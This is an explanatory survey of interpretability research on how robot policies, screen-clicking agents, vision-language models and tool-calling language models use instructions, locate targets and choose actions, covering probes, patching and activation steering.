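Fang and colleagues instructed π0.5 to do different tasks that were possible in the same scenes. On average, it touched the requested object in 30.8% of episodes and the original task's object in 65.6%. In one group of tasks, removing the original object from the scene raised the rate of touching the requested object from 39.3% to 68.5%. The original object had evidently been drawing the arm away from requests that the policy could partly follow.

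When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 episodes (96.7%). Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't follow the meaning of instructions. But the negated instruction still names the object and the action, so a policy that responded to those words and ignored the "not" would behave the same way.

They also found that changing the object's name did not significantly affect where π0.5's gripper ended up, and the fruit policy studied by Bhardwaj and colleagues ignored a swapped name in 10 of 10 episodes. However, Zhang and colleagues found that a new name usually sent π0.5's arm to a new place. The studies used different scenes and measures, so the name's influence is still an open question.

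A model that doesn't respond to an instruction may still encode information about it. Linear probes on late layers classified the kind of instruction each model had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy.

Training gives a policy little reason to use the instruction if the scene nearly always determines the task. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained without any instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. *APT* (2026) derives a limit on how much a policy's training error can suffer from ignoring language:

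error with images only ≤ error with images and instruction + ε

Here ε is an upper limit on the average uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known, so when ε is small, ignoring the instruction barely affects the training error. Suppose the image settles the task in 99 of 100 scenes and leaves two equally likely tasks in the last. The average uncertainty is only 0.01 × 1 bit = 0.01 bits, but a robot that ignores the instruction would do the wrong task half the time in that last scene. *APT* argues that training tends towards ignoring the instruction because a policy that uses only images is simpler.

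### Success in the world and error on stored data

The same gap between average error and behaviour makes it harder to interpret a study that found strong effects of language. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of GR00T. They took 10,000 single steps from stored demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and changed the instruction in five ways, using synonyms, more general words, opposite directions (such as "right" for "left"), objects not in the scene, and an empty string. They then measured how far the predicted velocity was from the velocity that would produce the demonstrated motion.

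Both models reacted most strongly to opposite directions, especially in the early layers of the expert. They reacted much less to synonyms and absent objects. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests the exact noun matters little when the image already shows what to pick up.

Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left-hand plate to the right-hand one, a policy that follows it will move away from the demonstrated path, and its error will rise. But the error will also rise if the new word just disrupts the policy's predictions. They therefore claim only that language influences the motion, not that the models interpret it correctly. Running the robot with the changed instruction would show whether it goes to the right-hand plate.

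A policy can also have low error on stored steps but fail when it controls the robot. In the middle of a demonstration, the gripper is already on its way to the left plate, so the image alone shows where to go next. A robot acting on its own has to choose a plate first. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the policy is wrong by 1 on only the five steps that decide between the plates. Its average squared error is 0.05, but it goes to the wrong plate. Another policy might be wrong by 0.3 on every step, in random directions. Its average squared error is 0.09, but the errors largely cancel and the robot corrects the rest as it sees new images.

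These results don't contradict those of Grant and colleagues. A change of wording can alter the motion at every step without determining whether the task succeeds, and π0.5 may react to "left" while relying on the scene for the rest. Wulff and Cangelosi also regard the two studies as complementary.

### When the gradient shortcut fails

To find the layers where the wording matters, Wulff and Cangelosi used two forms of patching. One was ordinary activation patching, from the run with the original instruction into the run with the changed one, a layer at a time:

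effect = error(with original activation) − error(without it)

This takes a separate run for every place they want to test. The other, *attribution patching*, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the slope of the error with respect to each activation:

effect ≈ (original activation − changed activation) × slope

The estimate uses the slope from the run with the changed instruction and assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the original activation. If the slope changes, the estimate can be far off. For example, the tanh function from the section on torques has a slope of about 0.01 at x = 3, so the estimated change in output from moving x to 0 is about −0.03, but the true change is −0.995. The CoinRun researchers avoided this problem by averaging the slope along the way, which takes more computation.

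The shortcut worked well in GR00T N1.7, where the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, not clearly different from zero. The worst cases involved opposite directions. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates had the wrong sign and were far too small, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. A negative effect means that restoring the original activation reduced the error, as it should if the policy uses the direction word.

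Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that π0.5's response to direction words has a threshold or saturates, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. GR00T's response must be closer to a straight line over the range they tested. They don't know why the two models differ. Direction words can't be the whole explanation, because leaving them out raised π0.5's correlation only to 0.097.

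Their map of which layers matter in π0.5 comes mostly from the shortcut, so it needs checking. They ran true patching, which is more reliable, on only some of the layers. Those results support a strong effect of direction words in π0.5, but they can't show how it compares with the effect in unpatched layers.

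## Screen agents choosing where to click

Some agents operate a computer or a phone. They receive a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the alignment menu", and output an action, such as clicking, scrolling or typing. For a click, the agent must also specify a point on the screen, and many agents write its coordinates as text, one digit at a time. When a click misses, the model may have chosen the wrong button, or chosen the right one but located it imprecisely. The network may also have represented the button's position correctly but failed to write the correct digits. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

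### Writing a point as digits

Most screen agents are language models with an attached vision encoder, which cuts the image into small squares and computes a vector for each. An adapter converts these vectors into image tokens, and the language model processes them together with the instruction.

To click at x = 473, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and writes the highest-scoring one, "4". It then runs again with the "4" added to its input and writes "7", and a third time to write "3". It writes the y coordinate the same way. Each digit depends on the ones before it, and the model can't change a digit after writing it.

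Suppose the right button extends from x = 460 to x = 490. The effect of one wrong digit depends on its place:

| Wrong digit | x written | Distance from 473 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 473 | 0 | Hit |
| Last: 8 instead of 3 | 478 | 5 | Hit |
| Middle: 9 instead of 7 | 493 | 20 | Misses by 3 |
| First: 5 instead of 4 | 573 | 100 | Misses by 83 |

Many agents express these numbers in thousandths of the screen's width rather than in pixels. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, an error of one in the first digit moves the click by 384 pixels, while the largest possible error in the last digit, nine, moves it by about 35.

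Standard training treats the digits as separate labels, as it does the action bins of some robot policies. Neighbouring positions on the screen can also have no digits in common, as with 399 and 400. If a button lies across that boundary, 3 and 4 are both good first digits, but 3 must be followed by 9 and 4 by 0. A model that wrote 4 and then 9 would miss by about 90 units.

### Which digit is uncertain

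Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, used the difference between digits to predict which clicks would be wrong. For each digit, they computed the entropy of the model's probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p. This is 0 if one digit has all the probability, 0.69 if two are equally likely and 2.30 if all ten are. They then averaged the entropies, weighting each digit by its place value:

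uncertainty = (100 × H(hundreds) + 10 × H(tens) + H(units)) / 111

Two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata show why the weights matter:

| Click | H(hundreds) | H(units) | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.19 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 2.06 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

The correct click looked more uncertain than the wrong one by the plain average. The model gave both clicks a 0.98 probability of being correct, so its own judgement did not distinguish them.

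The paper's text counts seven open agents, although one of its tables lists eight. The researchers tested them on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 tasks in professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, and ScreenSpot-v2, which has 1,272 tasks on ordinary phone, web and desktop screens. Averaged across agents, the entropy of the units digit separated correct from wrong clicks with a score of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The tens digit scored 0.77 and the hundreds digit 0.82. For the three main agents, these were the scores of several signals on ScreenSpot-Pro:

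| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Plain average of digit entropies | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Weighted average | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

The hundreds digit alone did almost as well as the weighted average (mean 0.847 versus 0.851). The lower digits matter more once the hundreds digit is right. Among 619 EvoCUA-8B clicks in the same hundreds range as the target, the tens digit was the best single signal at 0.812, compared with 0.746 for the hundreds digit.

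MAI-UI-8B clicked correctly in 49.4% of ScreenSpot-Pro tasks and 94.5% of ScreenSpot-v2 tasks, while EvoCUA-8B did so in 35.2% and 91.0%. Newer agents have passed 50% on ScreenSpot-Pro, although Li and colleagues describe accuracy below half as the limit for the strongest open agents. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PixelOne*, measured 72.0% for UI-Venus-2-9B, which also writes its coordinates as text.

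The pattern probably arises because a spread of 100 units or more covers several buttons, while a spread of a few units usually stays within one. Uncertainty in the first digit would then reflect doubt about which button to click. *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result from *What Happens Before Decoding?* (2026) that the model fixes the target while processing the prompt, and writing the digits only refines the coordinates. However, if a button spans the coordinate 400, the first digit can be very uncertain even though both likely answers are correct.

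### Near misses and wrong icons

*Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked at where wrong clicks land. ShowUI-2B, a small screen agent, hit the target in 75.9% of tasks on the original ScreenSpot. Another 8.6% of its clicks landed within a relative distance of 0.05 from the target, accounting for over a third of its misses. But 6.1% of clicks landed more than 0.30 away, too far for imprecise aim to explain.

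The researchers then placed unusual icons at random on Windows wallpapers and asked ShowUI-2B and another small agent to find one of them. They sorted the misses into those close to the target, those close to another icon and those close to neither. Many were close to the target, and few were close to neither. However, the sorting is biased towards the target because it checks the distance to the target first. A click squarely on a neighbouring icon counts as close to the target if the target is near enough.

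Tao and colleagues also examined the logits of the digits. If a model writes 6, one would expect 5 and 7 to have higher logits than 1 or 9. This pattern often did not hold, especially when the click landed near another icon or near nothing. They therefore proposed a *Peak Sharpness Score*, meant to be high when the chosen digit has a high logit and the logits decrease smoothly on either side.

When the chosen digit is 0 or 9, the formula can't measure smoothness. It averages the nine differences between successive logits, so the middle values cancel, leaving (logit of 9 − logit of 0) / 9. A smooth slope and a jagged one with the same endpoints therefore get the same score. When Li and colleagues compared this score with theirs, they used only the gap between the two highest logits, which scored between 0.718 and 0.826 for the three main agents. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether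 smoothness is informative.

### Where the network holds a position

Two studies of general vision-language models seem to have conflicting results about which part of the network represents position. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and one of InternVL-3.5. They trained a probe at each layer to predict an image token's row and column from that token alone.

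The probes did well in the early layers of the vision encoder and badly in its last ones. In the language model, accuracy started low and rose again, peaking at layers 12 and 13 in the two LLaVA models and at layer 7 in InternVL. The adapter's output still clearly marked the four corners of the image. The researchers suggest that the language model uses the corners to work out where each row of tokens ends and so rebuild the layout from a one-dimensional sequence.

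They also changed the image tokens and asked the models to draw a box around a named object in a photograph. The score is the average share of boxes that pass three standards of overlap with the true box:

| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | InternVL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Object's tokens replaced by an average | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Similar number of random tokens replaced | 35.1% | 45.3% | 70.5% |
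| Object's tokens shuffled among themselves | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

When the researchers copied some of the object's tokens into the squares around it, the predicted box grew to match. They conclude that the object's tokens act as a container, meaning that the area they cover determines the box and their arrangement inside it hardly matters. That holds for LLaVA, but InternVL lost 34.9 points when they shuffled the object's tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the drop as slight.

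To find where the language model uses this information, Schaumlöffel and colleagues took 50 photographs and made copies with the object painted out. They then patched the output of one attention head at a time from the original into the copy. Only a few heads made the right box much more probable, mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. In LLaVA, these are roughly the layers where position is easiest to read. In InternVL, they are about ten layers after that point, so looking in the layer with the best probe result would have missed them. Removing the heads most important for naming objects also damaged the boxes, which fits the researchers' view that the models identify an object before they locate it.

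Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. They used probes to predict the coordinates of a named shape, such as the red square, in simple scatter plots with up to 16 coloured shapes. In the vision-encoder layers that feed the language model, the probes were 100% accurate in all three models. In the language layers, accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision, rose gradually but stayed below 100% in LLaMA-3.2, and remained fairly high in InternVL3.

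Most of the disagreement probably arises because the probes have different targets. One predicts a token's own position, regardless of what the token shows, while the other predicts the location of a particular shape. Suppose a token in the last encoder layer represents "red square" but contains no information about its own position. The first kind of probe would fail on it. The second could still succeed if it received all the tokens in order, because the order would give the position. In patching experiments by Tartaglini and colleagues, swapping only the tokens at the shape changed the answer less and less in deeper encoder layers, which suggests that information about the shape's location also spreads to other tokens.

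The two studies also used different kinds of images, and neither used screenshots. The token probes used ordinary photographs, while the other study used plots with a white background, labelled axes and only 64 possible positions. The choice of models is a less likely explanation, since both studies included a version of InternVL and a model whose encoder was trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with captions.

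### Located but not expressed

Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to the handover from the vision encoder to the language model. The encoder contained the right coordinates even when the answer was wrong, and LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on most of the basic questions when the researchers supplied the coordinates in the text. This improvement shows that obtaining the coordinates was the difficult step, but it doesn't show where in the network that step failed. The researchers note that a probe can read information that the model ignores, and that a linear probe can miss information that the language layers hold in another form.

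A failure could also come later, when the model has to express a place it has found. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, tested this with 200 photographs, each divided into nine cells. The model Qwen3-VL-4B had to choose the cell that contained a named object, and only the description of the cells changed:

| Description of the cells | Correct |
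|---|---|
| English names, such as "top-left" | 68.5% |
| Coordinates from 0 to 999 | 59.5% |
| Pixel coordinates | 20.0% |

Guessing would give 11.1%. Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- In a similar test with colours, replacing colour words with numbered labels cost about a point, so the model can answer with a digit.
- In a test with synthetic images, the prompt with 0–999 coordinates was slightly longer than the one with pixels but scored 15.8 points higher, so the length of the prompt isn't the cause.
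- With 16 cells, English names scored 26.0% and pixels 7.5%, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing.
- When each coordinate had the wrong English name beside it, the model followed the pixel coordinate in 16.0% of cases and the name in 25.0%. With 0–999 coordinates, it followed the coordinate in 45.0% and the name in 14.0%.

In another control, the question gave a pixel coordinate and asked which of six objects was there. Accuracy was 92.5%, only 3.5 points lower than with an English name. Frontera Del Valle concludes that the model has trouble with coordinates mainly when it has to give them as answers. But this control is harder to interpret, because accuracy was still 93.5% when the question added a wrong place name to the coordinate. The model may have been choosing whichever listed object it could find anywhere in the photograph.

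Most of the loss seems to come from unfamiliar units. Qwen3-VL learned to locate objects on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and on that scale the penalty was 9 points instead of 48.5. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched Qwen3-VL with English names but was 39 points better with pixels and 54 points worse with 0–999 coordinates. Among commercial models, GPT-4o showed no penalty and Gemini lost 11.1 points. The test was also multiple choice, so the models only had to match a place to a printed coordinate, not produce one. The paper predicts a smaller gap for models trained on their own coordinate format, as screen agents are.

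### Clicking without ordinary digits

If digits were the main obstacle, agents that avoid them should click more accurately. Engineers have tried several replacements, and x = 473 would look different in each:

| Format | Output for x = 473 |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical tokens | Three tokens: "x, hundreds, 4", "x, tens, 7" and "x, ones, 3" |
| Single-token coordinate | The number 0.473, produced together with y |
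| Region selection | The square covering pixels 448 to 479, then a pixel inside it |

Hierarchical tokens are the smallest change from writing coordinates as ordinary digits. In *Hi-Token*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave every combination of axis, decimal place and digit its own token, 60 in all. For x = 473, the first token narrows the range to 400–499, the second narrows it to 470–479, and the third gives 473. They compared this with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, one for each value, in which 473 and 474 are unrelated tokens. On a set of photographs, 31.7% of the boxes from the hierarchical version matched the true box almost exactly, against 26.3% for the 1,000-token version after extra tuning. Ordinary digits also narrow the range step by step, so this comparison doesn't show that labelling the axis and place improves on them.

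In *PhysMoE*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) replaced the digits with a regression head that outputs x and y together as continuous numbers. Their model produced coordinates 8.31 times as fast as the fastest comparable model they tested, and its average score on robot-related pointing tasks was 15.7% higher than the starting model's. The researchers also gave coordinates their own feed-forward layers, so these gains can't be attributed to the output format alone.

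Regression has the same weakness here as in the robot policies that had to steer around an obstacle. If an instruction could equally mean either of two buttons, the loss that Liu and colleagues use for fixed points is lowest somewhere between them. Their loss for targets that cover an area accepts any point inside. That helps when one object has several good places to touch, but not when it is unclear which of two objects the user wants. A model that writes coordinates as digits can give each button half the probability and then pick one.

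PixelOne selects a region directly, in one forward pass. It scores every image token against the instruction, picks the best one, which covers 32 by 32 pixels, and then scores the pixels inside it. Because it clicks the single highest-scoring pixel, it can miss a button that has most of the probability. For example, if ten pixels on the button have a probability of 0.09 each and one pixel outside it has 0.10, the click misses, although the button has 90% of the probability. Tian and colleagues changed the training loss to rank pixels on the button above those outside. Models that write coordinates as digits are less likely to miss in this way, because the first digit pools the probability of a hundred neighbouring values.

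On ScreenSpot-Pro, the larger version of PixelOne scored 72.0%, the same as UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes out its coordinates. Averaged over four benchmarks, the larger PixelOne was slightly less accurate (83.8% against 85.0%) but faster (0.43 seconds per click against 0.58). Avoiding digits does not guarantee accuracy. GUI-Decisions-31B also needs only one pass, but it shrinks large screenshots and uses fixed coordinate bins, and it scored 12.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

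A variant of PixelOne trained on far fewer examples picked the wrong square for 506 of 1,581 targets and the wrong pixel in the right square for another 185. Wrong regions were therefore more than twice as common as imprecise aim, even though the model didn't have to write coordinates. Together with the tie between PixelOne and UI-Venus, this suggests that writing digits is not the main obstacle for well-trained screen agents, though it may matter more for general models working with unfamiliar units.

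### Choosing the action and choosing the button

A screen agent must also decide whether to click at all. GUI-JEPA, a small agent for phones, has separate parts for judging possible actions, so Wang and colleagues could damage one and see which decisions suffered. It takes its options from the *accessibility tree*, the phone's own list of what is on the screen. They include up to 80 buttons and other elements, plus general actions such as scrolling in four directions or going back. Each option gets the sum of two scores, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one:

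total score = score from the screen image + score from the text

The image part combines the screenshot with a description of the option, which contains its action type and either its coordinates or its scroll direction. The text part compares the instruction with the words on each element. The researchers left the text part alone and changed the image part at test time. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

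| Change to the image part | With an instruction for each step | With only the overall goal |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions shuffled among all options | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Descriptions shuffled within each action type | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Step that adds the description removed | 24.9 | 14.0 |

Shuffling among all options can turn a click into a scroll, while shuffling within a type can only swap one click for another or one scroll direction for another. Shuffling within a type caused less than half as much loss, mostly from changed scroll directions. Clicks accounted for about 5 of the 10.8 points lost with only the goal. The image part therefore mainly determines the action type and scroll direction, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the choice between buttons to the text part.

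The design partly imposes this division, because the text part gives every general action a score of zero, so it can't distinguish scrolling up from scrolling down. Its role in choosing buttons would be clearer if the researchers had also shuffled the words among the elements. GUI-JEPA also receives the position of every button from the phone, so for a click it only has to pick an item from a list. A model that writes "click" and then a coordinate such as "473" has to find the button in the image, and it may use the same layers to choose the action and the location.

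## Language models choosing a tool and filling in its arguments

A language model that calls a weather service doesn't have to find anything on a screen. It writes the whole action as text, with separate slots for the action type and its parameters. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool use, defines a tool as a name, a description, a list of parameters and a function that does the work. To use the tool, the model writes its name and some arguments that fit the list of parameters:

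`{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon"}}`

The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input.

This line involves three choices: calling a tool instead of answering directly, calling "get_weather" instead of another tool, and filling in "Lisbon". By the time the model reaches the city, the tool's name is already part of its input. Researchers have changed the first two choices by editing activations, but they know much less about the third.

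### Whether to call a tool

The language model Qwen3-8B starts every tool call with a special marker, so its first choice, whether to call a tool, depends on whether that marker has the highest logit when the model begins its answer. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that a single verb could decide this. They gave the model a programming task and a tool for writing files, with written reasoning switched off. The model called the tool when the request began with an execution verb such as "write" or "save", but answered in text when it began with an analysis verb such as "discuss" or "review". The researchers kept only pairs of prompts that showed this contrast, so the results don't measure how often a verb is decisive in general.

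Activation patching showed where the decision becomes available. Copying the activation at the last position of the prompt in layer 24 from an execution prompt into its analysis counterpart produced a call every time. Gong and colleagues averaged the difference over 300 pairs:

tool-call vector = average of (activation with execution verb − activation with analysis verb)

On 200 other pairs, adding this vector turned every text answer into a call, and subtracting it turned every call into text. Adding it raised the marker's average logit from 25.11 to 32.50, slightly above the average of 32.28 on execution prompts. The increase was (32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03 times the natural difference.

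The vector also worked on requests to search the web, query a database or send an email, after the researchers adjusted its length for each domain. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls and adding it started a call in 70.0% of text turns. Random vectors changed at most 1.5%. Similar vectors in six other models varied in strength. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, adding its vector started a call in only 7.5% of text turns in such conversations.

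### A default that analysis verbs suppress

The vector is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't show how much each side contributes to it. If execution verbs push the activation 5 units towards a call and analysis verbs push it 1 unit away, the difference is 6, but it is also 6 if the pushes are 1 and 5 units respectively. Gong and colleagues argue that the second case is closer to the truth. In their account, the prompt makes a call likely by default, and analysis verbs suppress it.

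To find the source of the default, they removed parts of the prompt and measured the marker's average probability:

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and call format | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role and call format | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Call format only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role and tool description | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 |

The instructions on how to format a call create the default, and the tool description makes the model more sensitive to the request. The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because a model whose prompt lacks the marker might write a call in another format, which this measure would not count.

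How much of the effect counts as suppression depends on the baseline. In a separate set of 300 tasks, the model called the tool in 100% of cases with an execution verb, 86.7% with a neutral verb, 32.3% with no verb and 0% with an analysis verb. Analysis verbs lower the rate more than execution verbs raise it if the baseline is a neutral verb, but the reverse is true if the baseline is no verb. The neutral verbs were "consider", "handle", "take", "use" and "process", most of which sound like instructions to act.

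The evidence from inside the network is stronger. The researchers broke down the feed-forward layers' outputs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In layers 20 to 23, where most of the difference builds up, features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much as features more active on execution prompts. Removing the five strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while removing random suppressing features resulted in a rate of 2.5%.

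The researchers also swapped the feed-forward outputs of these four layers between paired prompts. Analysis prompts given execution outputs led to a tool call 95.0% of the time, but execution prompts given analysis outputs still led to one 93.0% of the time. In the second case, the swap moved the activation about three quarters of the way towards its analysis counterpart along the tool-call vector. The model evidently stops calling tools only when the activation is close to the analysis end, which fits the idea that calling is a default that takes strong suppression to overcome.

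However, the effect of an analysis verb depends on whether the available tool can perform the action the verb describes. "Review" led to a call in 4% of cases with the file-writing tool, but in 100% with a tool for submitting reviews.

### More than two options

A model can make the wrong choice even when it doesn't call a tool. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, distinguish between calling a tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. They trained a classifier to detect likely errors from the model's activations, then steered the model only on the requests it flagged.

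In 87 test cases, Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. Steering moved 52 of them away from the call, but only 38 ended in the correct refusal, and the other 14 ended in a different mistake. In another model, Phi-3.5-mini, steering corrected 55 more decisions than it spoiled, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to. Tests of the tool-call vector also need to check the text that replaces a call, since it could be a useful answer, a question or a refusal.

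### Tool vectors

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which tool a model chooses once it has started a call. Their main prompts end just before the tool's name, so the model only has to fill in the name and what follows.

For each tool, they take two or three requests that should lead to it, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?". They record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and average the results. This average is the *tool vector*. To steer from tool a to tool b, they add part of the difference between the two vectors to the residual stream h of a new request:

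h ← h + α × (vector of b − vector of a)

They usually set α to 0.7. Suppose the weather tool has the vector (4, 1), the search tool has (1, 3), and a new weather request has (3.8, 1.2). Subtracting the weather vector from the search vector gives (−3, 2), and adding 0.7 times this difference to the request's vector gives (1.7, 2.6). The request's cosine similarity to the weather vector falls from 1.00 to 0.73, and its similarity to the search vector rises from 0.59 to 0.97.

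The main test used 15 tools, which make 210 ordered pairs, and requests that had not been used to compute the vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion weights, steering made the models produce the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, they named the target in 0% to 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs. The rates depend on which tools were tested, and allowing for this widens the uncertainty to about 20 percentage points either way.

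Finding the tool vector most similar to the model's activations can also identify the tool a request needs. This is weaker evidence than steering, because a small text encoder given only the request did about as well, so the activations may simply reflect the request's topic. Two further tests suggest that the activations reflect more than topic. Among tools that all concern airline bookings, steering still switched the model's choice in 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B. When Wu and colleagues deleted the requested tool from the list but kept the request the same, the activations changed in a way that helped predict which other tool the model would name.

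### Choosing a tool or raising the score of its name

Steering might work only by raising the logit of the first token of the tool's name, without affecting how the model chooses a tool. Similarly, fixing an "up" neuron in a robot policy can directly raise the score of an action token.

To test this, Wu and colleagues built an *output direction* from the output layer's weights for the two tools' first tokens. Moving along it raises the target's score relative to the original tool's. They compared it with the steering direction at different depths, using edits of equal length. They also removed the part of the steering direction that lay along the output direction and stretched what was left to the original length. These are the numbers of switches out of 210, on a list where every tool's name began with a different token:

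| Model and layer | Steering direction | Output direction | Steering without output part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, middle | 108 | 37 | 101 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last | 187 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, middle | 123 | 69 | 103 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last | 188 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 63 | 9 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | 165 | 210 | 1 |

After the last layer, only a normalisation step and the output layer remain. The output layer computes each token's logit from how far the activation extends along that token's direction, so an edit at this point can change the tool name only by changing the logits. An edit in a middle layer still passes through the later layers, and it can lead them to produce a different name even if its direction barely affects the logits at that point.

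The steering direction therefore affects part of the choice before the name's score is settled. But it has an advantage in only some of the network, and about 70% of the way through Gemma and Llama, the output direction already switched more pairs. The researchers had also picked the middle layers because the two directions differed most there, but the steering direction still switched more pairs at those layers when they repeated the test with other requests.

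Patching provides evidence about activations that occur naturally. Wu and colleagues ran a model on two requests for different tools and copied the difference between the activations from one run into the other. Then they copied only the part of the difference along the steering direction. In the layers where the full patch had a substantial effect, this part alone produced 30% to 84% of that effect. Tool vectors thus capture some of the difference that the model uses to choose a tool, but other parts of the activations also contribute.

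### Shared first words and similar tools

Four of the 15 tools have names that start with "get": get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions. An edit at the last position of the prompt in the last layer affects only the first token of the name. Steering from get_weather to get_news therefore raises the score of "get", which the model would have written anyway. The model then continues with "_weather" based on the unedited prompt.

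This limits the main result to 165 switches. The model can be switched to each of the 11 tools with unique first tokens from any of the 14 other tools, which makes 154 possible switches. It can also be switched from each of those 11 tools to one "get" tool, whichever it writes after "get", which adds 11 more. The three strongest models reached 161 to 163 switches. Renaming the tools so that no two shared a first token raised Gemma 3 4B from 119 switches to 187.

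Steering also fails on some tools with similar meanings. It never switched send_email to send_message in the three models tested. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to tool vectors that point in nearly the same direction, but these two names also share a first word, so the first-token limit may be the actual cause. The vectors for get_weather and fetch_weather were even more similar, yet steering switched that pair in two of four trials in each model. On a benchmark with ten similar tools per request, steering switched 64% to 68% of calls overall, and 47% to 57% when the two tools were among the most similar.

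Real interfaces show the limit more clearly. In one test, the list contained 15 tools from ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, with three tools from each of five domains. All the tools in a domain had names with the same first token. These were the results of steering between domains, out of 30 pairs:

| Model | Right domain | Right tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 | 12 |
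| Qwen 3 4B | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 8 |

A hit rate of about a third would be expected if steering selected only the domain, because each domain has three tools. A direction built from domain averages, with no information about individual tools, gave exactly the same hits and misses. Steering between tools in the same domain never worked. Results were more mixed on two sets of customer-service tools. Across the eight models, steering succeeded 47% to 77% of the time with an airline's tools and 10% to 77% of the time with a shop's.

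### Arguments that follow the name

Steering the name often changes the arguments too. Wu and colleagues give these examples from Gemma 3 4B:

| Request | Switch | Original argument | New arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the weather in Tokyo?" | Weather to search | "Tokyo" | "weather in Tokyo" |
| "Translate hello to French." | Translation to music | "hello", "fr" | "hello", as the song |
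| "Set alarm for 7am." | Alarm to directions | "7am" | From "current location" to "nearest hospital" |
| "Set alarm for 7am." | Alarm to stock price | "7am" | "AAPL" |

In the first two cases, the model reused words from the request. In the other two, the request contained nothing suitable, so the model made up a plausible value. Llama 3.1 8B filled in the stock symbol "ALRM", apparently adapted from "alarm". The researchers chose these examples for illustration, so the examples don't show how common each outcome is.

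A control tested whether steering had any effect on the arguments beyond changing the name. Wu and colleagues wrote the new tool's name directly into the prompt and let the model continue without steering. They then measured how often the arguments had the right structure, over 30 pairs of tools:

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, no intervention | 87% | 60% | 90% |
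| New name written into the prompt | 70% | 27% | 53% |
| New name through steering | 70% | 23% | 43% |
| New name written in, parameters renamed p1, p2 and so on | 10% | 0% | 30% |

Writing in the tool's name and steering the model to it gave similar results, and Llama's gap disappeared when the researchers counted only pairs where steering had switched the name. This agreement is expected, because an edit that affects only the first token can influence the arguments only through the name. The last row suggests that models rely on familiar parameter names such as "city" to decide what to put in each argument.

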